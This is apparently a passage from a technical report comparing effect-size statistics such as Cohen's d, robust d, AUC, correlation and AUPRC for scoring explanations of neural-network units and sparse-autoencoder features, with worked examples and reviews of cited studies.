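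Firing rates therefore vary widely. The SAEs in that study keep the 64 strongest of 8,192 features on each input, so the average feature fires on 0.8 percent of inputs, but some fire on nearly every input and others never fire. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, counted a feature as active if it fired more than ten times in ten million inputs, so an active feature can fire on anywhere from about one in a million inputs to all of them.

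That early paper also looked for a link between heavy tails and interpretability. It scored each feature's interpretability with the method OpenAI had used on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Across SAEs of different sizes, the correlation between this score and kurtosis was 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in the accompanying table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

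Cunningham and colleagues expected some link between heavy tails and interpretability. A direction that corresponds to no particular concept picks up small contributions from many concepts, and their sum is roughly normal, so a heavy tail should indicate a direction that corresponds to a concept. The argument is plausible, but because the correlation is weak, a heavy tail is poor evidence that any particular feature is interpretable.

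### What a few extreme values do to d

Statisticians often illustrate the damage with the contaminated normal (or mixed normal) distribution, which John Tukey surveyed in 1960. In a common version, 90 percent of the values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 percent come from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. A graph of the mixture looks much like a normal curve with slightly thicker tails.

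If two groups have this distribution and their means differ by 1, the variance of each is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the standard deviation is 3.30 and Cohen's d is 1/3.30 = 0.30. Without the contamination, d would be 1.00. An effect that Cohen would have called large now looks small, although nine in ten values are as well separated as before. Wilcox (2022), in *One-Way and Two-Way ANOVA*, describes this as a small departure from normality masking a large effect among most of the participants.

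The AUC falls only from 0.76 to 0.72, because an extreme value can make the pairs that include it almost random but doesn't affect the others. In 81 percent of pairs, neither value comes from the wide curve, and the value from the higher group is larger in 76 percent of those. That share drops to 54 percent when one value comes from the wide curve, which happens in 18 percent of pairs, and to 53 percent when both do, which happens in 1 percent. The weighted average is 0.72.

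These figures describe whole populations, and a small sample may behave differently. A set of five images has a 59 percent chance of containing no value from the wide curve, so d calculated from sets that small is often near 1 and occasionally far off. A set of fifty almost always contains at least one such value. Contamination also doesn't always make a difference harder to detect with a significance test. In *Power of the t Test for Normal and Mixed Normal Distributions*, Thompson, Green and colleagues (2023) report conditions in which the t-test detects a difference more often with mixed normal data than with normal data.

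The contaminated normal is symmetric, whereas the extreme activations of many units are all on the high side. An extreme value then shifts the mean as well as the spread, and the direction of the error depends on which set contains it. In the running example, B's activations are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20. The 20 makes B look much better than most of its inputs justify, and replacing it with another 4 lowers B's control-standardized difference from 2.56 to 0.51. The highest control activation, 5, makes A look much worse, and replacing it with a 2 raises A's score from 1.28 to 2.79.

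### Trimming and winsorizing

Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values. A 20 percent trimmed mean is the average of the values left after discarding the lowest fifth and the highest fifth. Winsorizing instead replaces each value in the lowest fifth with the smallest of the remaining values, and each value in the highest fifth with the largest, which keeps the number of values the same. The winsorized standard deviation is the ordinary standard deviation of the values after this replacement.

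Algina, Keselman and Penfield combined the two in 2005 as a robust version of Cohen's d:

robust d = 0.642 × (trimmed mean of A1 − trimmed mean of A0) / pooled winsorized standard deviation

Multiplying by the constant 0.642 makes robust d equal to d for normal data, because winsorizing a standard normal curve reduces its variance from 1 to 0.412 and its standard deviation to √0.412 = 0.642. *Robust Confidence Intervals for Effect Size* prints the constant as 0.643, which makes no practical difference. A formula in Wilcox has a more serious error. It divides the winsorized variance by 0.642 instead of 0.412, which makes effect sizes about 25 percent too large.

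For the running example, including explanation C (6, 8, 12, 24, 50), the steps give:

| Inputs | Trimmed mean | Winsorized values | Winsorized standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control set | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 |
| Explanation A | 3.00 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 1.67 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 | 2.05 |
| Explanation C | 14.67 | 8, 8, 12, 24, 24 | 8.20 |

For A, the difference between the trimmed means is 2.5 and the pooled winsorized standard deviation is 0.44, so robust d is 0.642 × 2.5 / 0.44, or about 3.7. For B, it is about 0.6. The gap between A and B is much wider than with Cohen's d, partly because winsorizing removes all the variation from A. Five inputs are too few for this method, because trimming leaves only three to average.

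Algina, Keselman and Penfield (2006), in *Confidence Intervals For An Effect Size When Variances Are Not Equal*, use the winsorized standard deviation of one group instead of pooling. With the control set as that group, the scores are:

| Explanation | Cohen's d | Robust d, pooled | Robust d, control set only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.47 | 3.66 | 3.05 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| C | 1.87 | 1.99 | 17.26 |

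The pooled version ranks A above C, for the same reason d* does. The control-only version gives a sensible order, with C first and B last, and its expected value does not depend on the number of controls. It also corrects the main fault of the control-standardized difference, which ranked B above A because of a single input.

The robust statistic is also easier to estimate reliably. Algina and colleagues simulated skewed and heavy-tailed data and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling each dataset. When they divided the ordinary mean difference by one group's ordinary standard deviation, the interval contained the true value as little as 82 percent of the time. The interval for the robust version contained its true value between 93.9 and 96.9 percent of the time in all 120 tabulated conditions.

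### Robust d against Cliff's delta

It is less clear whether robust d withstands heavy tails better than a rank-based score. *Is Cliff's δ more robust to kurtosis than robust Cohen's d?* (Duguay, 2022) compared three statistics in 32 simulated conditions, half with normal and half with mixed normal data. Non-normal data affected robust d the least, followed by Cliff's delta and then Cohen's d. In the 810-condition simulation described earlier, however, the AUC did slightly better than robust d. The two findings seem to conflict, because Cliff's delta is the AUC on another scale (2 · AUC − 1).

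The scale probably explains much of the disagreement. For the contaminated normal with a shift of 1, the true values are:

| Statistic | Without contamination | With contamination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 1.00 | 0.30 | −70% |
| Robust d | 1.00 | 0.89 | −11% |
| Cliff's delta | 0.52 | 0.44 | −16% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.72 | −6% |

Robust d ranks between the AUC and Cliff's delta. The larger simulation measured errors as a percentage of the true value, which favours the AUC because its value with no effect is 0.5, while that of Cliff's delta is 0. The same shift in the pairs is therefore a larger percentage of Cliff's delta. In both simulations, Cohen's d is much worse than the AUC and Cliff's delta, which matters more for choosing between explanations than the order of those two.

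### Where trimming fails

Trimming works when there are a few extreme values among many ordinary ones, but most SAE features are zero on most inputs. If a feature is silent on 99 percent of the controls, all of its control activity is in the top 1 percent, which trimming discards and winsorizing replaces with zeros. The trimmed mean and the winsorized standard deviation are then both 0, so the control-only version of robust d divides by zero. The same happens to any feature that fires on less than a fifth of the controls.

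Pooling avoids the division by zero if the matching texts still have some spread, but the result is hardly usable because it depends so heavily on the number of controls. Suppose the feature fires with a strength of 10 on 20 of 50 matching texts. After trimming, the mean for the matching texts is 3.33, and the winsorized standard deviation is 4.95. Robust d is 0.61 with 50 controls and 13.8 with 50,000, because the extra zeros shrink the pooled standard deviation. If the feature fires on less than a fifth of the texts in both groups, robust d is 0/0.

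Trimming less does not solve the problem. Even 2 percent trimming would remove all the control activity of a feature that fires on 1 percent of controls, and it would do little to limit contamination in a unit that is usually active.

Heavy tails can also be a problem among the few inputs on which a sparse feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on 1 percent of controls and 40 percent of matching texts, with the same average strength when it fires in either set. If it always fires at the same strength, its control-standardized difference is 3.9. If the firing rates and average strength stay the same but the standard deviation of its nonzero control activations is three times their mean, the difference is only 1.2. Robust d doesn't help, because the control-only version is undefined here and the pooled version depends on the set sizes.

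### Whether extreme activations are noise

The case for trimming is that extreme values provide little information about what the researcher wants to know. Algina and colleagues argue that researchers should be interested in quantities that a relatively small number of data points cannot change. In psychology, an extreme reaction time may come from a participant who looked away from the screen, and discarding it usually brings the estimate closer to the truth.

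A neural network has no such lapses, because the same input normally produces the same activation. But an extreme activation can still have a cause unrelated to the explanation. The ResNet18 neuron that INVERT first labelled "African chameleon" turned out to respond to Chinese text. If an image generator put Chinese characters in a picture, that picture could activate the neuron strongly, almost regardless of which explanation was being tested. Trimming would protect the score from such accidents.

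However, the strongest activations are often exactly what the explanation is meant to describe. Explanation methods commonly generate their text from the inputs that activate a unit most. Dong and Hu, following earlier work on monkeys, treat a heavy upper tail as a sign that a neuron is selective, which is a reason to study it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature whose high activations are mostly on apostrophes, while its weaker ones include other punctuation, so "apostrophes" describes the top of the range well but the rest less completely.

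Discarding 40 percent of the data by default is also hard to justify without knowing why the values are extreme, and Duguay doubts that it is sound even in psychology. The objection is stronger for an SAE feature, because trimming the control set removes every false alarm (an input that activates the feature but doesn't match the explanation). A feature that fires on 10 percent of unrelated text would then look as specific as one that never does.

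The evaluator can look at the input and generate more like it, which psychologists usually cannot do. If stray text in a picture caused B's activation of 20, a new batch without text should produce nothing similar. If about one picture in five keeps activating the unit strongly, the extreme value is real and the explanation is probably too broad. Generating fifty more pictures takes little effort, and it is a better way to check whether the value is real than a fixed rule about trimming.

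### Scoring how often and how strongly

Another approach is to stop forcing silence and strength into one number. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of concept and control inputs on which the unit fires, and let h₁ and h₀ be its mean activations on only those inputs. For a unit that never goes below zero, the overall mean of each set is r × h. In the running example:

| Inputs | Share that activate the unit (r) | Mean when active (h) | Overall mean |
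|---|---|---|---|
| Control set | 50% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Explanation A | 100% | 3.0 | 3 |
| Explanation B | 60% | 8.3 | 5 |
| Explanation C | 100% | 20.0 | 20 |

B's mean is five times the control mean, but inputs matching B activate the unit only 1.2 times as often as the controls do, and 4.2 times as strongly. A's inputs activate it twice as often and 1.5 times as strongly. So B describes something that activates the unit only occasionally, which no single score in the earlier sections makes clear.

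Trimming becomes useful again once the zeros are counted separately, because a trimmed mean or a median of the nonzero activations limits the influence of extremes without erasing the feature's activity. But few values are left. If a feature fires on 4 percent of 50 matching texts, its strength is estimated from two activations, and if it never fires on the controls, h₀ is undefined.

The same division shows what the AUC measures for a sparse feature. Let AUC⁺ be the AUC calculated only from inputs on which the unit fires. With half credit for ties,

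AUC = r₁(1 − r₀) + ½(1 − r₁)(1 − r₀) + r₁r₀ · AUC⁺

The first term covers pairs in which only the concept input activates the unit, the second covers pairs in which neither does, and the third covers pairs in which both do. Pairs in which only the control input activates the unit add nothing to the AUC. Activation strength therefore affects only the third term, which cannot exceed r₁r₀. For a feature that fires on 40 percent of matching texts and 1 percent of controls, that limit is 0.004, so the AUC lies between 0.693 and 0.697 however strongly the feature fires. For units that are mostly silent, the AUC is almost entirely a comparison of firing rates, so an evaluator who cares about strength has to report it separately.

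*GSSMD* (2020) describes a statistic from biology that behaves similarly. It is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions, with a sign to show which mean is higher. In simulations, Park, Khan and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of one group's values with outliers. Once the outliers were far enough from the rest, the score equalled the share of values replaced, and moving them farther away did not change it. For a feature that is silent on all the controls and fires on 40 percent of matching texts, the score would be 0.40.

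That is easy to interpret, but Park and colleagues estimate the overlap from histograms with only about 11 bins for 1,000 values. If the bins are equally wide and one activation is a hundred times larger than the others, nearly all the activations fall into the first bin and the two sets appear to overlap almost completely. Comparing the firing rates directly is safer for sparse features.

Some researchers put the two parts back together by multiplying. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, study models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained more than 520 SAEs on these models and looked for features that represent concepts such as particular motions or objects. For each feature they calculate

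score = d × freq

where d is Cohen's d between tasks that involve the concept and tasks that do not, and freq is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active.

The weighting favours features that are active often enough to matter to the robot's behaviour, but d already penalizes silence, so the weighted score penalizes it twice. Suppose there are equally many samples with and without the concept, and a feature fires at a fixed strength on 2 percent of the first group and none of the second. Its d is only 0.20, and multiplying by its overall frequency of 1 percent reduces the score to 0.002.

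Weighting d by how often a feature fires can also favour a less specific feature. For example, one feature might fire on 60 percent of samples with the concept and never on the others, while a second fires on all samples with the concept and on 60 percent of the others. If both fire at a fixed strength and half the samples have the concept, d is 1.73 for the first and 1.15 for the second. The first fires on 30 percent of all samples and the second on 80 percent, so the second gets the higher weighted score, 0.92 compared with 0.52.

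The weighting does not affect the choice between explanations of a single feature, because the feature's frequency across all the samples multiplies every explanation's score by the same amount. It matters only when a researcher compares features, where the scores also depend on how common each concept is. A feature that fires on every sample of a concept found in one task in twenty, and on nothing else, has a frequency of about 5 percent. An equally specific feature for a concept found in half the tasks has a frequency of about 50 percent, and with the same d it would score ten times as high.

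## Rare concepts, correlation and precision-recall scores

Suppose the explanation of an SAE feature is "text about beekeeping", and one text in a thousand is about beekeeping. The feature fires on 90 percent of those texts and on 1 percent of all others, always at the same strength. The AUC is high, at 0.945, but most of the texts that activate the feature are not about beekeeping. In a million texts, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 about beekeeping and on 9,990 of the others, so about eleven in twelve activating texts don't fit the explanation.

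The AUC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of all inputs that match the explanation. The correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve both change with the base rate. Psychologists disagree about whether an effect size should depend on it.

### From d to the correlation

Give every input a label of 1 if it matches the explanation and 0 if it does not. The Pearson correlation between the activations and these labels is the point-biserial correlation, r. Write p for the base rate, D for the raw mean difference and s for the pooled standard deviation within the two sets. Then:

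- the variance of the labels is p(1 − p)
- the covariance of labels and activations is p(1 − p)D
- the variance of all the activations together is s² + p(1 − p)D², because the gap between the two means adds to the spread within the sets

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

r = p(1 − p)D / √[p(1 − p) · (s² + p(1 − p)D²)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(1 − p)s turns D/s into Cohen's d and leaves

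r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The term 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4 when half the inputs match, 51 when 2 percent do and about 1,000 when 0.1 percent do. McGrath and Meyer calculate that a d of 0.80 gives a correlation of .37 at a base rate of 50 percent, .33 at 25 percent and .11 at 2 percent. A single ImageNet class has a base rate of 0.1 percent, so even a d of 6.5, about the average score of the correct labels for ResNet18 in the CoSy check, gives a correlation of only .20.

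One of their examples is a hopelessness questionnaire that researchers used to predict suicide among psychiatric patients. About 1.3 percent of the patients killed themselves. Their scores were well above those of the others (d = 0.73), but the correlation between score and suicide was only .08. Most patients with high scores did not kill themselves, so the questionnaire predicts poorly whether any one patient will do so. It may still be useful compared with other ways of predicting something so rare.

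McGrath and Meyer conclude that neither r nor d is always better. They prefer r for judging how well one thing predicts another in a real setting, and d for measuring how much a treatment changes an outcome or for applying a result to a setting with a different base rate. They suggest reporting both when the two diverge.

They also warn that researchers often study equal numbers of rare and common cases, which inflates r, and they advise putting the real base rate into the formula. This advice matters for generated concept sets because the number of generated images otherwise determines p. With 50,000 photographs and a d of 6.5, r is .20 for 50 generated images and .88 for 5,000.

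### The case for ignoring the base rate

Ruscio and Gera argue that the AUC generalizes better to other research contexts because group sizes do not affect it. In their height example, r is .71 when the sample has equal numbers of men and women but can fall almost to zero when nearly everyone is the same sex, while the AUC does not change. Smithson also lists insensitivity to the base rate as an advantage of the AUC.

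The argument is strong when group sizes reflect only whom the researchers managed to recruit. It is weaker for explanations, because the share of inputs that match depends partly on the explanation. "Dogs" matches more pictures than "dalmatians", which is why "dogs" is the better explanation for a unit that responds to all dogs.

McGrath and Meyer present as a drawback of r a result that shows how d and r differ. Researchers asked two groups of students to fake mental illness on a questionnaire and compared each group with real patients. The average d was 1.98 for one group, 2.39 for the other and 2.20 for both combined. The average r was .39 for the first group and .49 for the second, but .54 for both combined, which is higher than for either group alone.

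That is odd in a study of faking but useful for explaining units. The AUC barely rises when a label is broadened to cover more of what a unit responds to, as INVERT's preference for single classes showed. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on three equally common kinds of truck, each making up 0.1 percent of the images, and 0 on everything else. Labelling it with one kind gives an AUC of 0.999 and a correlation of 0.58. A label that covers all three raises both scores to 1, a gain of only 0.001 for the AUC but 0.42 for the correlation.

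The highest possible correlation depends on how the activations are distributed. It is 1 only if the unit has two levels of activation. McGrath and Meyer cite a limit of .79 for a normally distributed variable, which applies when the label splits the variable in half. If the label instead picks out exactly the top 1 percent, the correlation is only about .27, although the AUC is 1. A low correlation for a rare concept can therefore result from graded activations rather than a wrong explanation.

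### Precision and recall

A precision-recall score addresses the beekeeping problem. The evaluator chooses a threshold and calls every input above it active. Precision is the share of active inputs that match the explanation, and recall is the share of matching inputs that are active. Lowering the threshold from the highest activation to the lowest traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPRC. In practice, the evaluator computes this area by averaging the precision values recorded each time the threshold reaches a matching input. An unrelated explanation scores about p on average, whereas its AUC would be about 0.5.

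For the beekeeping feature, keeping the firing rates at 90 percent and 1 percent and changing only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | Active texts that match | AUC | Correlation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.945 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.945 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.945 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Both base-rate-sensitive scores fall as false alarms come to outnumber correct activations. This does not make them safe for rare concepts, as the running example shows. Its 5 matching inputs and 10 controls imply a base rate of 33 percent. To imitate a rare concept, let each control activation stand for about 500 inputs, which lowers the base rate to 0.1 percent:

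| Score | Base rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | any | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 33% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Correlation | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| AUPRC | 33% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| AUPRC | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

At the lower base rate, B overtakes A on both the correlation and the AUPRC. When explanations have equal base rates, the correlation ranks them in the same order as Cohen's d, which also puts B above A when controls far outnumber matching inputs. For the AUPRC, a fifth of B's matching inputs have an activation of 20, which is above every control, so their precision is 1 however many controls there are. A's highest activation is 4, and about 500 controls with an activation of 5 now rank above it.

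### Eighteen scores and two tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng built a framework called NeuronEval to find out which scores can detect a faulty explanation. It treats an evaluation as a comparison of two lists, a unit's activations on a set of inputs and the labels for the explanation on the same inputs. They fitted 19 existing evaluation methods into this form and tested 18 scores.

Their tests start from a unit with a known or presumed correct label and corrupt the labels. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random other inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 and counted the units on which it fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score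 had to fall on over 90 percent of units in both tests, and in simulations with ideal units.

They ran the tests in eight settings, including output and hidden units of image classifiers, units trained to detect features of birds, and the output units of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. For hidden units, which have no known label, they took the label that best overlapped with the top 0.5 percent of activations.

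Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. This report follows the usual practice of treating the label as the truth, so their "precision" is recall here, and their "recall" is precision. Their "inverse AUC" is the ordinary AUC of the earlier sections, and their "inverse AUPRC" is the AUPRC defined above.

The table's two middle columns give the percentage of units on which the score fell. The last column, where 1 is perfect, comes from a separate test on units whose concept is known.

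| Name in NeuronEval | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.877 |
| Cosine | Correlation without subtracting the means | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | How well labels pick out active inputs | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.841 |
| F1-score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.814 |
| IoU | Inputs both active and matching, divided by inputs that are either | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.814 |
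| Inverse AUPRC | How well activations pick out matching inputs | 99.2 | 95.6 | 0.690 |
| WPMI | How much likelier the concept is on active inputs than overall | 95.9 | 58.8 | 0.800 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over matching and other inputs | 64.2 | 99.5 | 0.809 |
| Precision | Share of matching inputs that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.804 |
| Inverse AUC | How well activations rank matching inputs above others | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.757 |
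| MAD | Raw mean difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.695 |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over active and inactive inputs | 98.7 | 53.7 | 0.798 |
| AUC | How well labels rank active inputs above inactive ones | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.765 |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that match | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are strongly active | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.661 |
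| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which label and activity agree | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.722 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | Rank correlation on the same kind of sample | 80.0 | 59.8 | 0.342 |
| Spearman | Correlation of ranks | 64.1 | 49.2 | 0.085 |

Only the first five pass. Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC and WPMI borderline. Inverse AUPRC passes on real units but narrowly fails in the simulations because it does not detect extra labels when half of all inputs match.

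Correlation was the most consistent of the five scores, falling on at least 97 percent of units in every setting and both tests. F1 and IoU pass on average, but in the output layer of a network that classifies places, they fell on only 57 percent of units when half the labels were missing. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird units, the cosine similarity score on known concepts dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores did not change. They recommend correlation over cosine similarity because a constant offset has nothing to do with what a unit detects.

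### Why the AUC and the raw mean difference fail

If 100 of 10,000 inputs match the explanation, an ideal unit outputs 1 on exactly those 100 and 0 on the rest.

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC (usual sense) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Control-standardized difference | infinite | 14 | infinite |

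Removing half the labels moves 50 active inputs into the control set, alongside 9,900 inactive ones. The control mean rises only from 0 to 0.005, and a matching input still outranks or ties with every control. The correlation falls much further because half of the unit's activity now has no label. If the concept covered half of all inputs instead of 1 percent, the raw mean difference would fall to 0.67 and the AUC to 0.83, so the problem comes from rarity. Results on the bird units, whose concepts each appear in at least 5 percent of the pictures, confirm this, as the AUC fell on every unit and the raw mean difference fell on over 95 percent of them.

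The same example shows why correlation can miss wrong labels under top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used to score its explanations of GPT-2 XL. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 inputs come from the most active 0.2 percent and 25 are random. Doubling the number of positive labels for the ideal unit mislabels about one in a hundred inactive inputs. In 78 percent of samples, the 25 random inputs include none of the mislabeled ones, so the correlation doesn't change.

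A score that "fails" may still change slightly, and the 0.001 threshold is arbitrary. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, removing half the labels lowers the ideal unit's AUC by only 0.00025. On the output units of ViT-B/16, the AUC fell by more than 0.0001 on 78 percent of units, by more than 0.001 on 21 percent and by more than 0.01 on 4 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues describe such scores as biased towards specific concepts. For random halves, "insensitive" is a better word, since a random half has about the same average activation as the whole. The bias appears when a narrower label selects the inputs that activate the unit most.

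Real narrower and broader labels gave similar results to random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used the ImageNet category hierarchy to replace broad categories with their largest subcategory. The AUC fell on 54 percent of units, compared with 52 percent for random halves.

### Does the verdict apply to CoSy?

In NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues attribute their "MAD" to CoSy, but the formula they print in both the main text and the appendix is the raw mean difference. CoSy divides that difference by the control set's standard deviation, so their published result does not directly test CoSy's score.

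In the ideal case, the control-standardized difference is infinite with the correct labels, because the controls do not vary, and drops to 14 when active inputs enter the control set. The drop would be smaller for real units. By the earlier calculation from the CoSy averages, it would be roughly 1 percent for ResNet18 and 5 percent for ViT-B/16 when half of a class's photographs become controls.

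In CoSy's own design, however, the score would not change, because the control set is fixed. For the ideal unit, 1 percent of the controls are active, so the control-standardized difference is 9.95 for both the correct explanation and any narrower one whose images all activate the unit. The criticism therefore holds for CoSy, but because of its fixed control set rather than the formula that NeuronEval tested.

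Switching to the correlation would not fix this. Suppose there are 50 generated images and 50,000 controls, and 1 percent of the controls match the concept but are not labeled as matches. The correct explanation of the ideal unit then gets a correlation of only 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that, for generated inputs, a score that ignores missing labels is in one respect desirable, because it does not penalize the correct explanation for unlabeled matches among the controls, but they object to relying on such a score alone.

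They suggest labelling every input with a model. They also suggest combining two measurements, such as the share of generated images that activate the unit and the share of active real images that match the explanation. The harmonic mean of the ordinary AUC and NeuronEval's reversed AUC also passed both simulated tests, but its results on known concepts were mixed.

### Units with known concepts

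The last column of the large table comes from a more direct test. Oikarinen and colleagues paired units whose concepts were known with correct and incorrect explanations, making more than a million pairs by their count. They scored every pair with each statistic and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. Because nearly all the pairs are incorrect, they summarized each ranking by its area under the precision-recall curve, then averaged over ten settings. Correlation averaged 0.877, their AUPRC 0.841, ordinary AUC 0.757 and the raw mean difference 0.695.

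The raw mean difference has a low average largely because it scores only 0.19 and 0.13 in two of the ten settings, which add units and labels for broad categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Over the other eight settings, it averages 0.83, against 0.89 for the correlation. A likely reason for the two low scores is that a unit for "dog" has nearly as large a mean difference for "beagle" as for "dog". Many such wrong pairs can rank above the correct pair for a unit that responds less strongly to its own class.

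The ordinary AUC has a more general problem, since it averages 0.78 even without those two settings. Wrong labels for similar classes often score 0.98 or 0.99, and when many do, small differences between units determine the order. The ordinary AUC did best on the bird units, where concepts are more common, and slightly beat the correlation in one of the two bird settings.

This test is stricter than choosing between explanations of one unit because it ranks all the pairs together, so scores must be comparable across units. A score could put the right explanation first for every unit and still do badly.

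The choice of units also favoured correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues used outputs after the final softmax or sigmoid, which lie between 0 and 1 and are often close to either end. Correlation can approach 1 for such units, but not for a hidden unit with graded activations. The researchers acknowledge that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones and caution against relying too strongly on these comparisons.

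The AUPRC score of 0.841 is for the reversed version, in which labels predict activity. With yes/no labels, that version has only one useful threshold and is close to the product of precision and recall. The usual AUPRC, which ranks inputs by activation, scored 0.690, below the raw mean difference. With broad categories and true labels, it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.88 for the reversed version. The usual AUPRC ignores how large the activations are, so a unit for "beagle" that ranks other dogs just behind beagles can score very well for "dog".

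### Whether rarity calls for AUPRC

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common claim among machine learning researchers that AUPRC is better than AUC when positive cases are rare. They found 424 papers making the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited no paper that makes it.

Their argument starts from a comparison of the two formulas. Let t be the activation of a matching input, F(t) the share of controls above t, and G(t) the share of all inputs above t. Averaging over the matching inputs,

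AUC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t) / G(t)

Near the top of the ranking, G(t) is small, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight. Suppose two of ten inputs match, and they rank second and tenth. The AUC is 0.44 and the AUPRC is 0.35. Moving the second-ranked match to first raises the AUC by 0.06 and the AUPRC by 0.25. Moving the tenth-ranked match to ninth also raises the AUC by 0.06, but it raises the AUPRC by only 0.01.

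McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUC for comparing models whose eventual use is unknown, and AUPRC when false alarms are expensive, as in choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests. By that reasoning, AUPRC suits an explanation meant to describe a unit's strongest activations, and AUC suits one that should hold over the whole range of activations.

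This seems to conflict with NeuronEval, in which the AUC fails because of rarity, only because the two papers vary different things. McDermott and colleagues compare models on the same labelled data, so p is the same for every model and cannot affect the choice. When an evaluator compares explanations of one unit, the activations stay the same and the labels change, so each explanation has its own p. A score that ignores p discards information about how much of the unit's activity each explanation covers. Their argument applies more directly to finding the unit that best detects a given concept, such as "horses", because all the candidate units share the same labels.

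They also show that AUPRC can favour groups with higher base rates. They simulated one group with a base rate of 5 percent and another with 1 percent, and repeatedly chose the changes that most improved the overall AUPRC. This helped the first group and, in the more realistic version, lowered the second group's AUC. An evaluator who mixes photographs and drawings could have a similar problem. If spaniels are five times as common among the photographs as among the drawings, the AUPRC of "spaniels" may mostly reflect how the unit responds to photographs.

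### Whose base rate?

Any score that depends on the base rate also depends on the dataset. Suppose a unit has a d of 3 for "dogs" on every dataset. With the same unit and explanation, the correlation is 0.67 if 10 percent of the pictures show dogs, 0.29 if 1 percent do and 0.09 if 0.1 percent do.

Standard datasets do not provide a natural base rate either. In ImageNet's validation set, coffee mugs and African chameleons are equally common, and dogs are abundant only because its makers included so many breeds. For a language model, the share of matching texts in a large sample of ordinary text is easier to defend as a base rate, but a feature for program code will have a much higher base rate in a programming tool than in a general chatbot.

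McGrath and Meyer recommend a separate estimate for each realistic base rate when a predictor is used in several settings. Someone evaluating explanations can do the same by reweighting the two sets to a base rate p, as in the beekeeping table, and reporting p beside the score.

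## Where the statistics rank explanations differently

For the original 15 inputs of the running example, two scores prefer explanation B and five prefer explanation A:

| Statistic | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 2.00 | 4.00 | B |
| Control-standardized difference | 1.28 | 2.56 | B |
| Cohen's d (pooled) | 1.47 | 0.81 | A |
| d* | 1.65 | 0.65 | A |
| Robust d (pooled) | 3.66 | 0.61 | A |
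| AUC | 0.89 | 0.61 | A |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.38 | A |

B leads on the first two scores because of a single input. B's activations are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20, and their mean stays above A's mean of 3 as long as the largest exceeds 10.

Cohen's d and d* reverse the order because the 20 also makes B's activations vary much more than A's. The AUC reverses it mainly because two of B's inputs give zero activation. If those two zeros were 3s, B's AUC would rise to 0.87, almost level with A's, but its d* would still be only 0.93, so the two causes are separate. Robust d ranks A higher because trimming discards the 20, along with one of the zeros.

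A leads on Cohen's d and the correlation only because the control set is small. Repeating each control five times would be enough to put B ahead, by 1.45 to 1.38 on Cohen's d and by 0.39 to 0.37 on the correlation, while d*, robust d and the AUC would still rank A higher.

If B's activations were 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, its mean would still be 5, and B would rank higher on all seven scores. The scores rank this pair differently only because B's activations are so uneven.

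### Benchmarks of explanation methods

It is hard to say how often a real choice between explanations depends on the statistic. The main benchmarks rank explanation methods by their average scores over many units, which can hide disagreements about individual units.

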